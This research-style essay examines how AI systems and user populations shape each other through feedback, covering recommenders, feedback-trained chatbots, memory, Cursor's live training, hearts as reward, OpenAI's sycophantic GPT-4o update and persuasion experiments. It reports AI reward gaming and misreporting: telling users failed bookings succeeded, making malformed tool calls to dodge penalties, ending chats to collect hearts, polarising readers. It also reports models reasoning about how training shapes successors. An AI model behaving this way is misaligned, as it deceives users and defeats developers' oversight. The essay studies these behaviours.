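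It learned a three-phase policy. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed left-wing readers left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed what kind of reader it had. In the second quarter it recommended mostly right-wing articles, and in the second half it returned to left-wing ones, which the reader was now more likely to click. It did the reverse with right-wing readers. It could not polarise the centrist reader, who mostly got the centrist articles they had preferred from the start.

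For the strongly left-wing reader, seven right-wing articles get about 2.1 fewer expected clicks than seven left-wing ones. If they raise the reader's chance of clicking from 40% to the limit of 75%, the next fifteen left-wing articles get 5.25 extra expected clicks. If articles could not change readers, showing the right-wing ones first would only lose clicks.

A much cruder policy earned about as much reward. It recommended articles at random for the first third of the session and then stayed with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans see this as a further cause for concern, because repeated training kept producing the polarising policy instead of this safer one. The result also suggests that avoiding user tampering might cost a company little. Because the simulation relies on a simplified rule about polarisation and a learning method that provably approaches the best policy,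 it shows that tampering can be an effective way to earn reward, but not that a commercial recommender would discover it.

### From recommenders to language models

The recommenders in these experiments were tiny by current standards, and their users followed fixed formulas. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model that had already had safety training. They repeatedly trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

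Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted encouragement. It learned to tell customers that failed bookings had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea anyway. It also learned to leave out the risks when users were unsure whether to try something harmful. Some of this happened even when very few simulated users rewarded it.

These conversations had only one or two turns, so the harmful influence did not need a long horizon or an outer loop that compared whole models. Encouraging someone who wants encouragement could just be fitting users as they are. The lies and omissions are closer to steering, because they earned better ratings by changing what users believed or did. The undecided users are the clearest case, because those who took the harmful step enjoyed it and then rated the rest of the conversation more highly. Williams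 and colleagues admit that this setup is unrealistic.

In their experiment, training favoured influencing individuals within a conversation. Because one model talks to everyone, such influence would reach a population even without a strategy that spans conversations. Real users might resist it better than simulated ones. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), which trained models to win over simulated audiences, suggests that real people might penalise fabricated information because they can draw on outside knowledge.

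### What a fixed model can take into account

Even if training has favoured some kind of influence, the finished model may contain no representation of that influence or its benefits. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) devised a test of whether a model responds to what it believes its actions will bring. They studied beliefs about the grader, the automated process that scores a model's answers. They trained two copies of a model on different invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task, while the other's implied that it rewards honesty. They then gave both copies a task that could be finished only by breaking a promise.

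Two copies of a late version of OpenAI's o3, from a training run without safety training, had the same history of rewards and differed only in the documents they had trained on. The copy whose documents favoured finishing the task broke the promise 87% of the time, while the copy whose documents favoured honesty broke it 9% of the time. For two such copies of an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The later version behaved more like the mouse than the thermostat in that it acted differently when it expected different consequences.

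The experiment was about graders, but a similar one could be about users. Researchers could give two copies of a chatbot opposite beliefs about how reassurance affects people over several months, then compare the copies' replies.

Asking the chatbot would be less informative. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) found that models report consistent preferences between outcomes, but that offering them their preferred outcomes did not improve their work. Written reasoning can also mislead. Williams and colleagues found that training had distorted their model's reasoning into justifications for whatever the feedback had rewarded.

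There is some evidence that a model can consider its successors without prompting. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes transcripts read at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming. GLM-5.3, a model from Z.ai, sometimes reasoned that training might reinforce a bad action and make similar actions more likely later, and took this into account when deciding what to do. Apollo found such reasoning in about one or two of every thousand runs, according to a statement quoted in thezvi's *Misaligned!*. The runs came from standard tests of cheating and resistance to shutdown, which did not mention training or future models.

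GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals its developer would want, but a model could use similar reasoning to protect bad goals. Højmark and Newman suspect that the habit grew out of reward-seeking and elaborate reasoning about tests and training, which OpenAI has also observed in its models.

This finding weakens the claim that a model cannot consider anything beyond the current conversation. It has little bearing on users, because GLM-5.3 considered how its actions could influence a later model through a training update, without any users in between. To steer a population deliberately, a model would also have to consider how its replies change people. If it wanted to influence its successors through those people, it would have to consider how the changes would affect the ratings or text used in training. Copies of one model might reach the same conclusion in many conversations without communicating,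 but nobody has yet observed them reasoning this way about users.

### Who acts

The sceptic is right that nobody has shown a frozen chatbot aiming at its user population, but this doesn't make the developer's staff the only possible actor. Training that selects outputs because of how they change people can steer users in a direction that no staff member chose. Calling the training process an actor in this causal sense does not excuse the developer, who chose the reward and can change it. More than one candidate can also qualify as an actor in the same case, just as the thermostat's designers qualify both alone and together with the thermostat.

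| Candidate actor | Evidence needed to call it the actor | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | With the same history of rewards, it replies differently when it has different beliefs about how its replies affect the user population | Experiments have found this for beliefs about graders, but not for beliefs about a user population |
| Training process, including any outer loop | The same process would produce a model that treats users differently if outputs could not change them | Simulations support this, but nobody has run the comparison on real users |
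| Developer | Staff expected a choice to change users, and would have chosen differently if they had expected a different change | This requires internal records; OpenAI's account of the April 2025 GPT-4o update describes a misjudgement, not a plan to change users |

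## How user feedback changes model behaviour

A user population's influence on an AI system depends on the feedback channels between them, because neither a model nor a training process can adapt to people it has no information about. The fastest channel takes seconds and changes only the text the model reads, while the slowest takes a year or more and changes the weights of a successor. A channel forms a closed loop if users' reactions to a system have actually changed what the system or its successor later produces for users.

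### Context and memory

A chatbot's reply depends on everything the user has written in the conversation. If the user objects to one reply, the next one changes within seconds, without any change to the weights or any decision by the developer's staff.

In 2024, Pan and colleagues described how a model that repeatedly revises its work in response to feedback can start to exploit flaws in that feedback, without any training. *COBALT* (2026), which studies models that write code over several attempts, finds that even recent models still do this in many cases when some of the tests they must pass are wrong. A user who insists on a mistake may put similar pressure on a model.

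Memory features extend this channel from one conversation to the next by condensing a user's past chats into a profile and placing it before later messages. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real chatbot use from 38 American students, who sent 90 messages each on average. They then asked five models for advice on personal dilemmas, with and without each student's history, and used an AI judge to check whether the advice suggested that the user had done anything wrong. Adding a memory profile raised excessive agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference for GPT 5.1 or Llama 4 Scout. Llama 4 Scout did become 15% more agreeable after synthetic conversations unrelated to the user, so part of the effect may come from having any long conversation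 in the model's context.

Agreeing with a user is a fault only when the user is wrong or needs correcting. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore counted only inappropriate agreement, using 3,298 messages written for invented users. Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. A conversation with a different invented user also raised it, while long analytical text lowered it slightly. A personal tone seems to make models more agreeable even when the personal details belong to someone else.

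The way software stores memories also affects sycophancy. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) finds that memory systems make models more sycophantic than the full chat history does, and that extracting memories contributes substantially to this. Perhaps a summary keeps a user's mistaken belief but drops the discussion in which it came up. When *PersistBench* (2026) switched memory off in five models, sycophancy fell substantially in all of them, but they still failed about 30% of the tests on average.

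A chatbot's memory of one user's complaints never affects its responses to another user, so each user has a separate feedback loop. But because all users share one model, memory can make the chatbot more flattering to most of them without any population-level feedback.

### What users do with the output

Developers can also train a model's weights on users' behaviour. The fastest well-documented example is Cursor, an AI code editor. SpaceX bought the company behind it in August 2026 and renamed the product Grok Build in November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

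Cursor's Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. It handled over 400 million requests a day in 2025. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) explains the model's training with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. The model therefore does best to suggest an edit only when the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it.

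Training follows the gradient of the average reward J:

∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a)].

Here s is the state of the user's code, a is the model's action, π is the probability the model gives to that action, and R is the reward. Each update makes well-rewarded actions more likely and badly rewarded ones less likely. The formula holds only for actions the current model took, so Cursor had to release each new version to users before it could collect data for the next. In September 2025, one round took 1.5 to 2 hours.

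The formula also assumes that the distribution of s does not depend on θ. But suggestions users accept become part of the code the model sees next. As written, the method fits the model to the situations users are in now and does not reward it for leading them into situations where they would accept more suggestions. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and takes some follow-on suggestions into account.

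The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Suppose users had accepted 40 of every 100 suggestions from the old model. The new model would make 79 suggestions, and users would accept about 51% of them, or still about 40. Most of the improvement seems to have come from withholding suggestions that users would have rejected.

By March 2026 Cursor was applying a similar method to Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands for users. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle that can release a new version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor gathers billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model's weights and runs tests to catch any serious decline. Cursor's staff design the reward and the tests.

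In A/B tests, the model's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Replies also came 10.3% faster, which alone might have pleased some users. The gains are modest, and the company gives no margins of error.

Composer also learned two ways to game the reward. Cursor originally excluded examples with malformed tool calls, such as a broken request to read a file, from the training data. The model therefore learned to make malformed calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as failures. Later, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. This would have sharply reduced how much it edited if Cursor had not changed the reward.

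Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with among real users than in a simulation, because people with work to do will not put up with them. That is plausible for a model that stops editing code. But both exploits relied on how Cursor converted behaviour into reward, and the company's own monitoring caught the second. A trick that users didn't notice, or that they liked, would be harder to find.

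Live feedback is also only one of the things that shape these models. When Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May 2026, it credited the model's improvement to larger-scale training, harder simulated tasks and new learning methods, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026).

### What users write back

Users give much more feedback in their messages than through ratings. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, examined about 36,000 turns between 372 Google developers and an internal coding assistant. The developers rated only 0.6% of the turns but expressed recognisable satisfaction or frustration in about 8%. Frustration was about seven times as common as satisfaction, partly because people have to explain what went wrong to get a better answer and have less reason to reply when the answer is good.

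Such messages can give a model information it would not work out alone. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) inserted errors into good answers and asked models to improve them. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86% of the errors unaided and 96% with simulated user feedback. The much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 43% unaided and 78% with feedback. For cases in which only the version written with feedback had fixed the error, the researchers asked a stronger model which version was better. For Gemini's answers, this judge picked the corrected version only 55% of the time. A developer who relies on an AI judge to decide which feedback is worth training on could therefore discard some of the most useful feedback.

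*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a training method that doesn't use a judge. The method shows a model the user's next message, works out how the model would have replied if it had already seen that message, and trains it towards the improved reply. Training on real conversations from WildChat, a public collection, made models better at following instructions without harming their other abilities. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes repeating such learning after each release, and contrasts this with the usual practice, in which a deployed model learns nothing from its interactions.

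Learning from user feedback can work for one round and still fail over many. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied small language models that worked on tasks for simulated users by day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. Some of its 127 runs lasted a simulated year. In an online shopping task, one judge relied on users' reactions and counted politely giving up as satisfaction. Three of its five runs collapsed after the first night of training. A more careful judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five runs stayed close to runs trained on true outcomes, but by day 60 its models did no better than models that had judged their own work.

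A second task showed a problem that reading feedback more accurately cannot remove. The simulated customers could not see whether the agent had done what they asked, and 80% of the attempts that the model learned from were failures for which customers had thanked it. Over two weeks of shopping, models that learned from a higher share of failures tended to end up worse, with a rank correlation of −0.81 across 97 runs. Larger models may be more robust, but their users often can't check the answers either.

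### Hearts as a reward

Ratings are scarcer than written reactions, but large developers have trained chatbots on them. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the hearts that people leave on messages from Meta's AI chatbot. Users leave a heart by pressing and holding a message, and about 0.1% of messages get one.

The team chose hearts partly because hearts predicted whether people would keep using the product. When the share of a user's first-day messages with a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. For thumbs-up, the figure was 5%.

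They then used one million examples to train a reward model, which estimates the probability that a reply will get a heart. Because hearts are so rare, they raised the share of examples with a heart to 10%. The training set contained 100,000 hearts, about as many as you would expect in 100 million ordinary messages.

To check the reward model, the researchers used it to score replies from ten versions of the chatbot to the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts that those versions had produced in live tests. A developer can use such a reward model to estimate the rate of hearts, one small part of the distribution map, for a model it has not yet released. However, none of the ten versions had been trained to get more hearts, and a prediction that works for ordinary models can fail for a model trained to maximise the predicted score.

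The researchers then trained for hearts directly. They trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, each with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness, 0.3 on safety, and either 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on the predicted chance of a heart. Each version took one to two days to train, so most of the delay in this channel comes from collecting ratings and scheduling releases. The researchers tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

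| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Both new versions were more cheerful, used more exclamation marks and asked about half as many follow-up questions. People often leave a heart as they finish a pleasant conversation, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get a heart. The version with the highest weight began ending conversations for no reason, with phrases such as "bye, sending love!" When users typed gibberish, it said goodbye repeatedly.

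This exploit took advantage of a habit that users already had, so the model did not need to change anyone. The habit was fairly weak, since even among messages containing "bye", only about two in a thousand would get a heart. Training still made "bye" almost four times as common.

### Whose hearts?

Users give about 1,000 hearts per million messages. In the live test, the two new versions would have received about 1,097 and 1,280 for the same number of messages, so the smaller gain is about 97 hearts.

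Han and colleagues' significance test treats every message as independent, but some people probably leave hearts far more often than others. If everyone who left any hearts left four, the margin of error would double. The gain of 97 hearts could then easily be chance, while the gain of 280 would still be hard to explain by chance.

The hearts also came disproportionately from conversations involving recommendations, personal writing or bonding with the AI, and the largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. People who use the chatbot for other tasks, such as fixing spreadsheets, have little influence on a model trained this way but receive the same cheerful replies.

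Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings have a similar problem, because people tend to rate when they are very pleased or very annoyed. Suppose 80% of users are satisfied, one satisfied user in a thousand gives a thumbs-up, and one dissatisfied user in a hundred gives a thumbs-down. Ten thousand users would produce 8 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down, an approval rate of 29%. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) warns that a plain average of ratings can miss a system's true quality by 40 to 50 percentage points. Developers can correct for this if they know who rates and how often, but in the paper's simulations, methods without good prior information were still off by 22 to 33 points.

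Even when ratings are representative, users may give them before they know a response's consequences. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, looking for ones that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Users who rated such conversations gave them a thumbs-up more often than usual. In a few cases, users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then came back to say they regretted it. Any thumbs-up they gave when the draft appeared would still have counted in its favour.

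Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three large collections of human choices between chatbot replies and found only a weak preference for the more agreeable one. In votes by real users of Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing models, the preferred reply was more agreeable in 28% of cases, less agreeable in 20% and equally agreeable in the rest. Much of that preference was for agreement with users who were right. For false claims about moral or personal matters, however, the gap in Chatbot Arena grew from 8 to 23 percentage points. In a collection drawn from annotators in five countries, the less agreeable reply to such claims was preferred slightly more often. Human ratings can reward flattery, but how much depends on who rates, what they are rating and how the developer asks. Training can also turn a weak preference into a conspicuous habit, as the goodbyes show.

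### A/B tests and the version called HH

An A/B test helps staff decide which finished version of a model everyone will get. It usually takes days or weeks and doesn't change the model's weights. In April 2025 OpenAI produced the GPT-4o update discussed earlier by combining A/B testing with ratings used as reward.

OpenAI traced the flattery to several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of memory, and fresher data. It initially assessed that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company's automated tests looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve launches measured sycophancy.

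In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reconstructed the decision for *The New York Times* from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had made many candidate versions and narrowed them to the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, a version known internally as HH stood out because users preferred its replies and were more likely to return the next day. By then, the return rate had become an important measure of success inside the company.

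HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which thought HH prolonged conversations and praised users too much. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, but three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss that problem.

OpenAI launched HH anyway, and its most vocal users hated it. One jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" and was told that the idea had potential. The test users and the people who complained may have been different people. Praise may also feel personal until users compare screenshots and see that everyone gets it. An A/B test, which records each person's use separately, would miss a reaction that depends on users talking to one another.

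The complaints led OpenAI to change the model within days, but the company could only switch to a version that already existed. It went back to GG, a version from late March. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said publicly that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic. GG was one of those updates, but OpenAI kept it because it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

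OpenAI promised afterwards to block launches over personality problems even when A/B tests looked good. GPT-5, its replacement for GPT-4o, was less likely to validate users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by October the head of ChatGPT had warned staff in a message that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. Population-level feedback was again pushing OpenAI towards a friendlier chatbot, even though staff now knew the risks.

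When versions of a model are tested on users, the users' responses determine which version is selected, but staff decide which versions to compare, what to measure and how long the test runs. Those decisions affect how much credit a version gets for changing its users.

### Retraining on text

User feedback reaches a model most slowly when people publish AI-assisted writing and developers later use it as training data. Nobody has to give this feedback deliberately. Writers decide what to keep, the developer's staff decide which text to use, and the delay is at least the time between one training generation and the next.

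The best-known worry about this channel is model collapse, in which models gradually lose quality and variety as each generation trains on the output of the one before. Kongsilp cites Shumailov and colleagues (2024) for the finding that such training can degrade a model.

Rare expressions can disappear when models train on the output of earlier models. As a toy example, suppose a model learns from 100 texts, one of which uses an unusual comparison, and then uses that comparison in 1% of its own texts. If a second model trains on 100 texts by the first, there is a 37% chance (0.99^100) that none of them contains the comparison. In that case, neither the second model nor any later one in the chain will use it. Common expressions are much less likely to be lost this way, so the writing becomes more uniform.

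Now suppose half of every training set is new text by people who still use the comparison 1% of the time. The comparison can still vanish from one generation, but the 50 human texts have about a 39% chance of bringing it back in each later one. The loss is permanent only if no outside text enters the chain. Real training sets are vastly larger, so the knowledge and phrasing at risk are much rarer.

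Selection also matters. Kongsilp's models all trained on their own attempts, and their results depended heavily on how many failed attempts the judge accepted. Similarly, people who publish the better of two AI drafts add information about what they value. A model trained on an earlier model's text will therefore not necessarily get worse. Whether it does depends on how much human writing remains in the training data, how well people and developers filter the rest, and whether the human writing stays varied when its authors also use chatbots.

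### Which channels are closed today

| Channel | What it senses | What it changes | Delay | Who decides | Closed today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Messages in the conversation | The text the model reads | Seconds | No one beyond the user and the model | Yes, for one user |
| Memory | Earlier conversations | A profile added to later prompts | Until the next conversation | Memory software | Yes, for one user |
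| Behaviour as reward | Accepted suggestions, surviving edits, unhappy follow-ups | Weights | Hours | Automatic training and tests, with a reward set by staff | Yes, at Cursor as of March 2026 |
| Ratings as reward | Hearts and thumbs | Weights | Weeks or months | Staff who weigh the rewards | Yes, in OpenAI's April 2025 update and Meta's live test |
| A/B tests | Ratings, preferences, return visits | Which version everyone gets | Days or weeks per test | Staff who approve releases | Yes |
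| Retraining on text | Published writing | Weights of later models | A year or so | Writers, and staff who choose the data | Partly |

The text channel is only partly closed because the evidence, such as the Sydney persona, covers just some of its links.

A general-purpose chatbot whose weights change continuously in response to all its users is still only a possibility. Cursor has come close in programming, where users react within the hour and can often see whether the code works. Someone who asks for marriage advice may not know for years whether it was good, but a model that updates every five hours would learn from their thanks long before then.

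## Whether populations measurably change in response to AI systems

Developers have documented several ways that users affect their models. There is less evidence about whether deployed systems change their users in measurable and predictable ways. A chatbot may alter the words in someone's essay, the opinion they give in a survey, what they still believe a month later, or what they do. One of these can change without the others, so evidence for one change is not evidence for the rest.

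### Why a launch is hard to study

Measuring the effect of a launch requires knowing what the population would have been like without the system, which nobody can observe. Researchers could compare users with non-users, but when a chatbot has over a billion weekly users, the people who don't use it probably differ from the rest in age, work and interest in technology. Comparing the same people before and after the launch doesn't isolate the system's effect either, because elections, wars and fashions also change what people write and think.

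A randomised trial deals with both problems, but it can still miss part of the effect, because people influence one another. Suppose that using a chatbot makes someone use a certain phrase 4 more times per 10,000 words. Hearing the phrase from others adds 6 more if everyone else uses the chatbot, and proportionally less if fewer people do. Giving everyone the chatbot would then raise the phrase's use by 10. In a trial that gives it to half the population, use rises by 7 among those who have it and by 3 among those who don't, a difference of only 4. The difference is 4 whatever share of people get the chatbot, so a bigger trial would not reveal the 6 that comes from hearing others.

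Influence can also cancel out. If two rival campaigns use equally persuasive chatbots, each chatbot may change people's opinions in a trial while the country's average opinion stays the same. A distribution map describes how the whole population responds to a deployed model, and a trial on individuals estimates only part of that response.

### Detecting feedback with added noise

*Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2014) describes a way to experiment on a system that everyone already uses. Its example is a search engine that promotes results it classifies as news. Promoted results get more clicks, and the classifier treats clicks as a sign of news, so its next prediction is higher. To detect this feedback, the engine adds a small random number to each prediction before acting on it. Because the random number is unrelated to the search result, if it correlates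 with the next day's prediction, the earlier prediction must have changed something in the world.

In the simplest case, tomorrow's prediction equals what it would have been without feedback, plus β times today's published prediction. Regressing tomorrow's predictions on the random noise added to today's gives an estimate of β. Its standard error is roughly s/(σ√n), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, s is the standard deviation of tomorrow's predictions, and n is the number of predictions. If σ is 0.1 and s is 1, then 10,000 predictions give a standard error of 0.1, which is too large to detect a β of 0.1. Controlling for today's prediction before noise is added reduces the standard error, because that prediction is usually close to tomorrow's. If it explains 96% of the variance, the remaining standard deviation is 0.2 and the standard error falls to 0.02.

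The method identifies how a small change in one prediction alters the next prediction for the same item. It cannot identify feedback that raises all predictions equally, so it would miss the 6 in the phrase example. It also doesn't show that people have changed, since users may click on a promoted result just because it is easier to see. Wager and colleagues tested the method on about 50,000 historical records to which they had added artificial feedback. They recovered the approximate shape of that feedback, but they did not measure how live users respond.

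### Changes in wording

Text changes a great deal when AI writes or edits it. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 55 to a group that could use a chatbot and 45 to a control group that could not. Twenty-seven of the 55 relied heavily on the chatbot to generate text. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among these heavy users than in the control group. Heavy users also rated their essays less creative and less in their own voice, although they were about as satisfied with the result.

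Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so the 68.9% does not come from a randomised comparison. Those with no firm view about money and happiness may have been more willing to let the chatbot write the essay, and might have written a neutral one anyway. Comparing all 55 with all 45 would avoid this, though the 12 people who refused to use the chatbot would dilute any effect.

A second experiment gives better evidence about cause. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, students drafted 86 essays on self-driving cars, which they then revised after feedback from an expert. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and feedback to three language models. The students had made small changes in many directions, while the models made larger changes, mostly in one direction, and produced essays unlike any the students had written. When asked for a general revision, the models cut pronouns by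 40% to 60%, whereas the students rarely changed any part of speech by more than 5%. Even when asked only to fix grammar, a model changed one student's view that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars to say that it was not ready *until* it could introduce them efficiently.

The models' effect on wording is lawful in the sense used earlier, because the same kind of request shifts the same kind of text in a predictable direction. But the models changed the text without changing the student, who might have rejected the new conclusion.

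The same thing seems to be happening in science. A detection tool classified 21% of some 75,000 peer reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference, as AI-generated. Abdulhai and colleagues compared reviews of about 9,000 papers that each had one review by a human and one by an AI. The AI reviews' scores were one point higher on average, and the reviews focused less on clarity and significance. Differences between papers can't explain this, since both reviews were of the same paper, but reviewers who have an AI write their reviews may give higher scores anyway. If they would otherwise have scored like their colleagues, AI raised the conference's average score by about 0.2 points.

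Speech is a better test than writing of whether people have changed, because few people paste a chatbot's words into a conversation. According to Abdulhai and colleagues, Yakura and colleagues showed in 2024 that people were starting to adopt chatbots' language patterns when speaking. Trends in word use are hard to interpret, though, because words also come into fashion for other reasons and some speakers read out text a chatbot wrote, as has happened in the British parliament. A convincing study would need to compare words that chatbots use unusually often with similar words that they don't, and to exclude prepared speeches.

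### Changes in stated opinion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on opinion. In these, 76,977 British adults talked for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Afterwards, their agreement with the model's position averaged 9.4 points higher than a control group's on a scale of 0 to 100. For the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, the estimated effect was 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at first.

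Persuasion rose fairly regularly with the number of factual claims in a conversation. Each additional claim went with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation between experimental conditions. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. Many of the claims were false, especially when a model was told to pack in information. Under that instruction, the share of accurate claims by one version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62%. But falsehood itself did not seem to help, since telling a model to make things up did not make it significantly more persuasive.

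Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested the role of information more directly. They compared AI with elite debaters, including four world champions, who had prepared for hours and could win up to £1,000. The AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. It replied almost instantly and wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited it to roughly human length and speed, its effect fell by about 4 points, and it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

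How far people move also depends on how settled their opinions are. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), more than 2,300 Americans talked with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. The conversations moved support by only 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, by contrast, a conversation favouring a candidate raised the share of people who said they would vote for that candidate by 6 to 10 percentage points. On a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs, the effects on support reached double digits. Predicting how a population will respond therefore requires knowing the state of its opinions as well as the model.

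Researchers disagree about how much conversation adds to AI's persuasiveness. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word written message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. But Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither interactive nor tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

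Among outcomes that depend on people rather than on edited text, stated opinion has the best evidence of a predictable response. The effect recurs across countries, issues and models, and it varies with the amount of information in roughly the expected way. But the participants were paid, and the models were instructed to persuade them. The control groups in both sets of trials by Hackenburg's teams had no persuasive conversation, and in the 2026 experiments they chatted with an AI about something else. The difference between the groups therefore measures the effect of an instruction to persuade rather than of ordinary chatbot use.

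Nature Asia (2025) points out that participants in the election experiments also knew the AI would try to persuade them. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, add that in real politics people can ignore a source and hear many competing messages. They estimate that political advertising shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point, so a chatbot's 3-point effect would be large for each person it reached. But if only one voter in a hundred had such a conversation, the national average would move by 0.03 points.

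Evidence conflicts on whether social media recommendations entrench or polarise people's views. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) cites randomised trials that found these effects and studies that found otherwise, and it lists one study, by Hosseinmardi and colleagues, on both sides. It reports that systematic reviews have not reached a definite conclusion.

### What remains after a month

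Changes in opinion measured by a survey can be brief. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues contacted participants again after a month and found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect on their opinions remained, so a shift of 10 points would shrink to about 4.

A deployed chatbot can also repeat its arguments. If someone had a similar conversation every month, and the effects added up and faded at this rate, an initial effect of 10 points would build towards about 17, or 10/(1 − 0.4). The trials don't show whether effects add up this way.

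The evidence from the American election is weaker than it first appears. Vargiu and Nai report that about a third of the effect persisted. This figure comes from a regression in which Lin and colleagues compared the change in each participant's answer immediately after the conversation with the change more than a month later. They interpret the coefficient of 0.34 as the fraction of the change that lasted.

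That coefficient could be positive even if the AI had persuaded nobody. Suppose opinions never change, but each answer contains a random error of a few points. If a participant's second answer is 4 points higher than their first, the first was most likely too low and the second too high. The third answer will then be about 2 points above the first on average, so half the "change" will seem to have lasted. Lin and colleagues argue that other influences are unlikely to explain their result because the first two answers were only about eight minutes apart, but random error can make two answers differ however short the gap between them.

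Comparing the randomised groups at follow-up avoids this problem. In that comparison, 26% of the effect on candidate preference remained, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero. The share of people who said they would vote for Harris was still 3 points higher among those who had talked with the pro-Harris chatbot, while the share for Trump did not differ. Lin and colleagues note that the follow-up sample was smaller. In their simulations, this kind of comparison detected a real lasting effect only 41% of the time, so the result doesn't show that the effect had vanished. The British trials therefore provide good evidence of belief change lasting one month, while the American trial is inconclusive.

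### Changes in action

People also act on what a chatbot tells them, at least when the action is easy. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing required participants to enter their name and email address on a separate website. A conversation of about seven minutes with a persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another, compared with a conversation on a neutral topic.

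The effect on donations was smaller in absolute terms. In the first study, participants gave the petition's sponsor 8p more from a bonus payment. In the experiments with debaters, the researchers also compared AI with professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, and the AI was more than three times as effective at raising real money for Save the Children.

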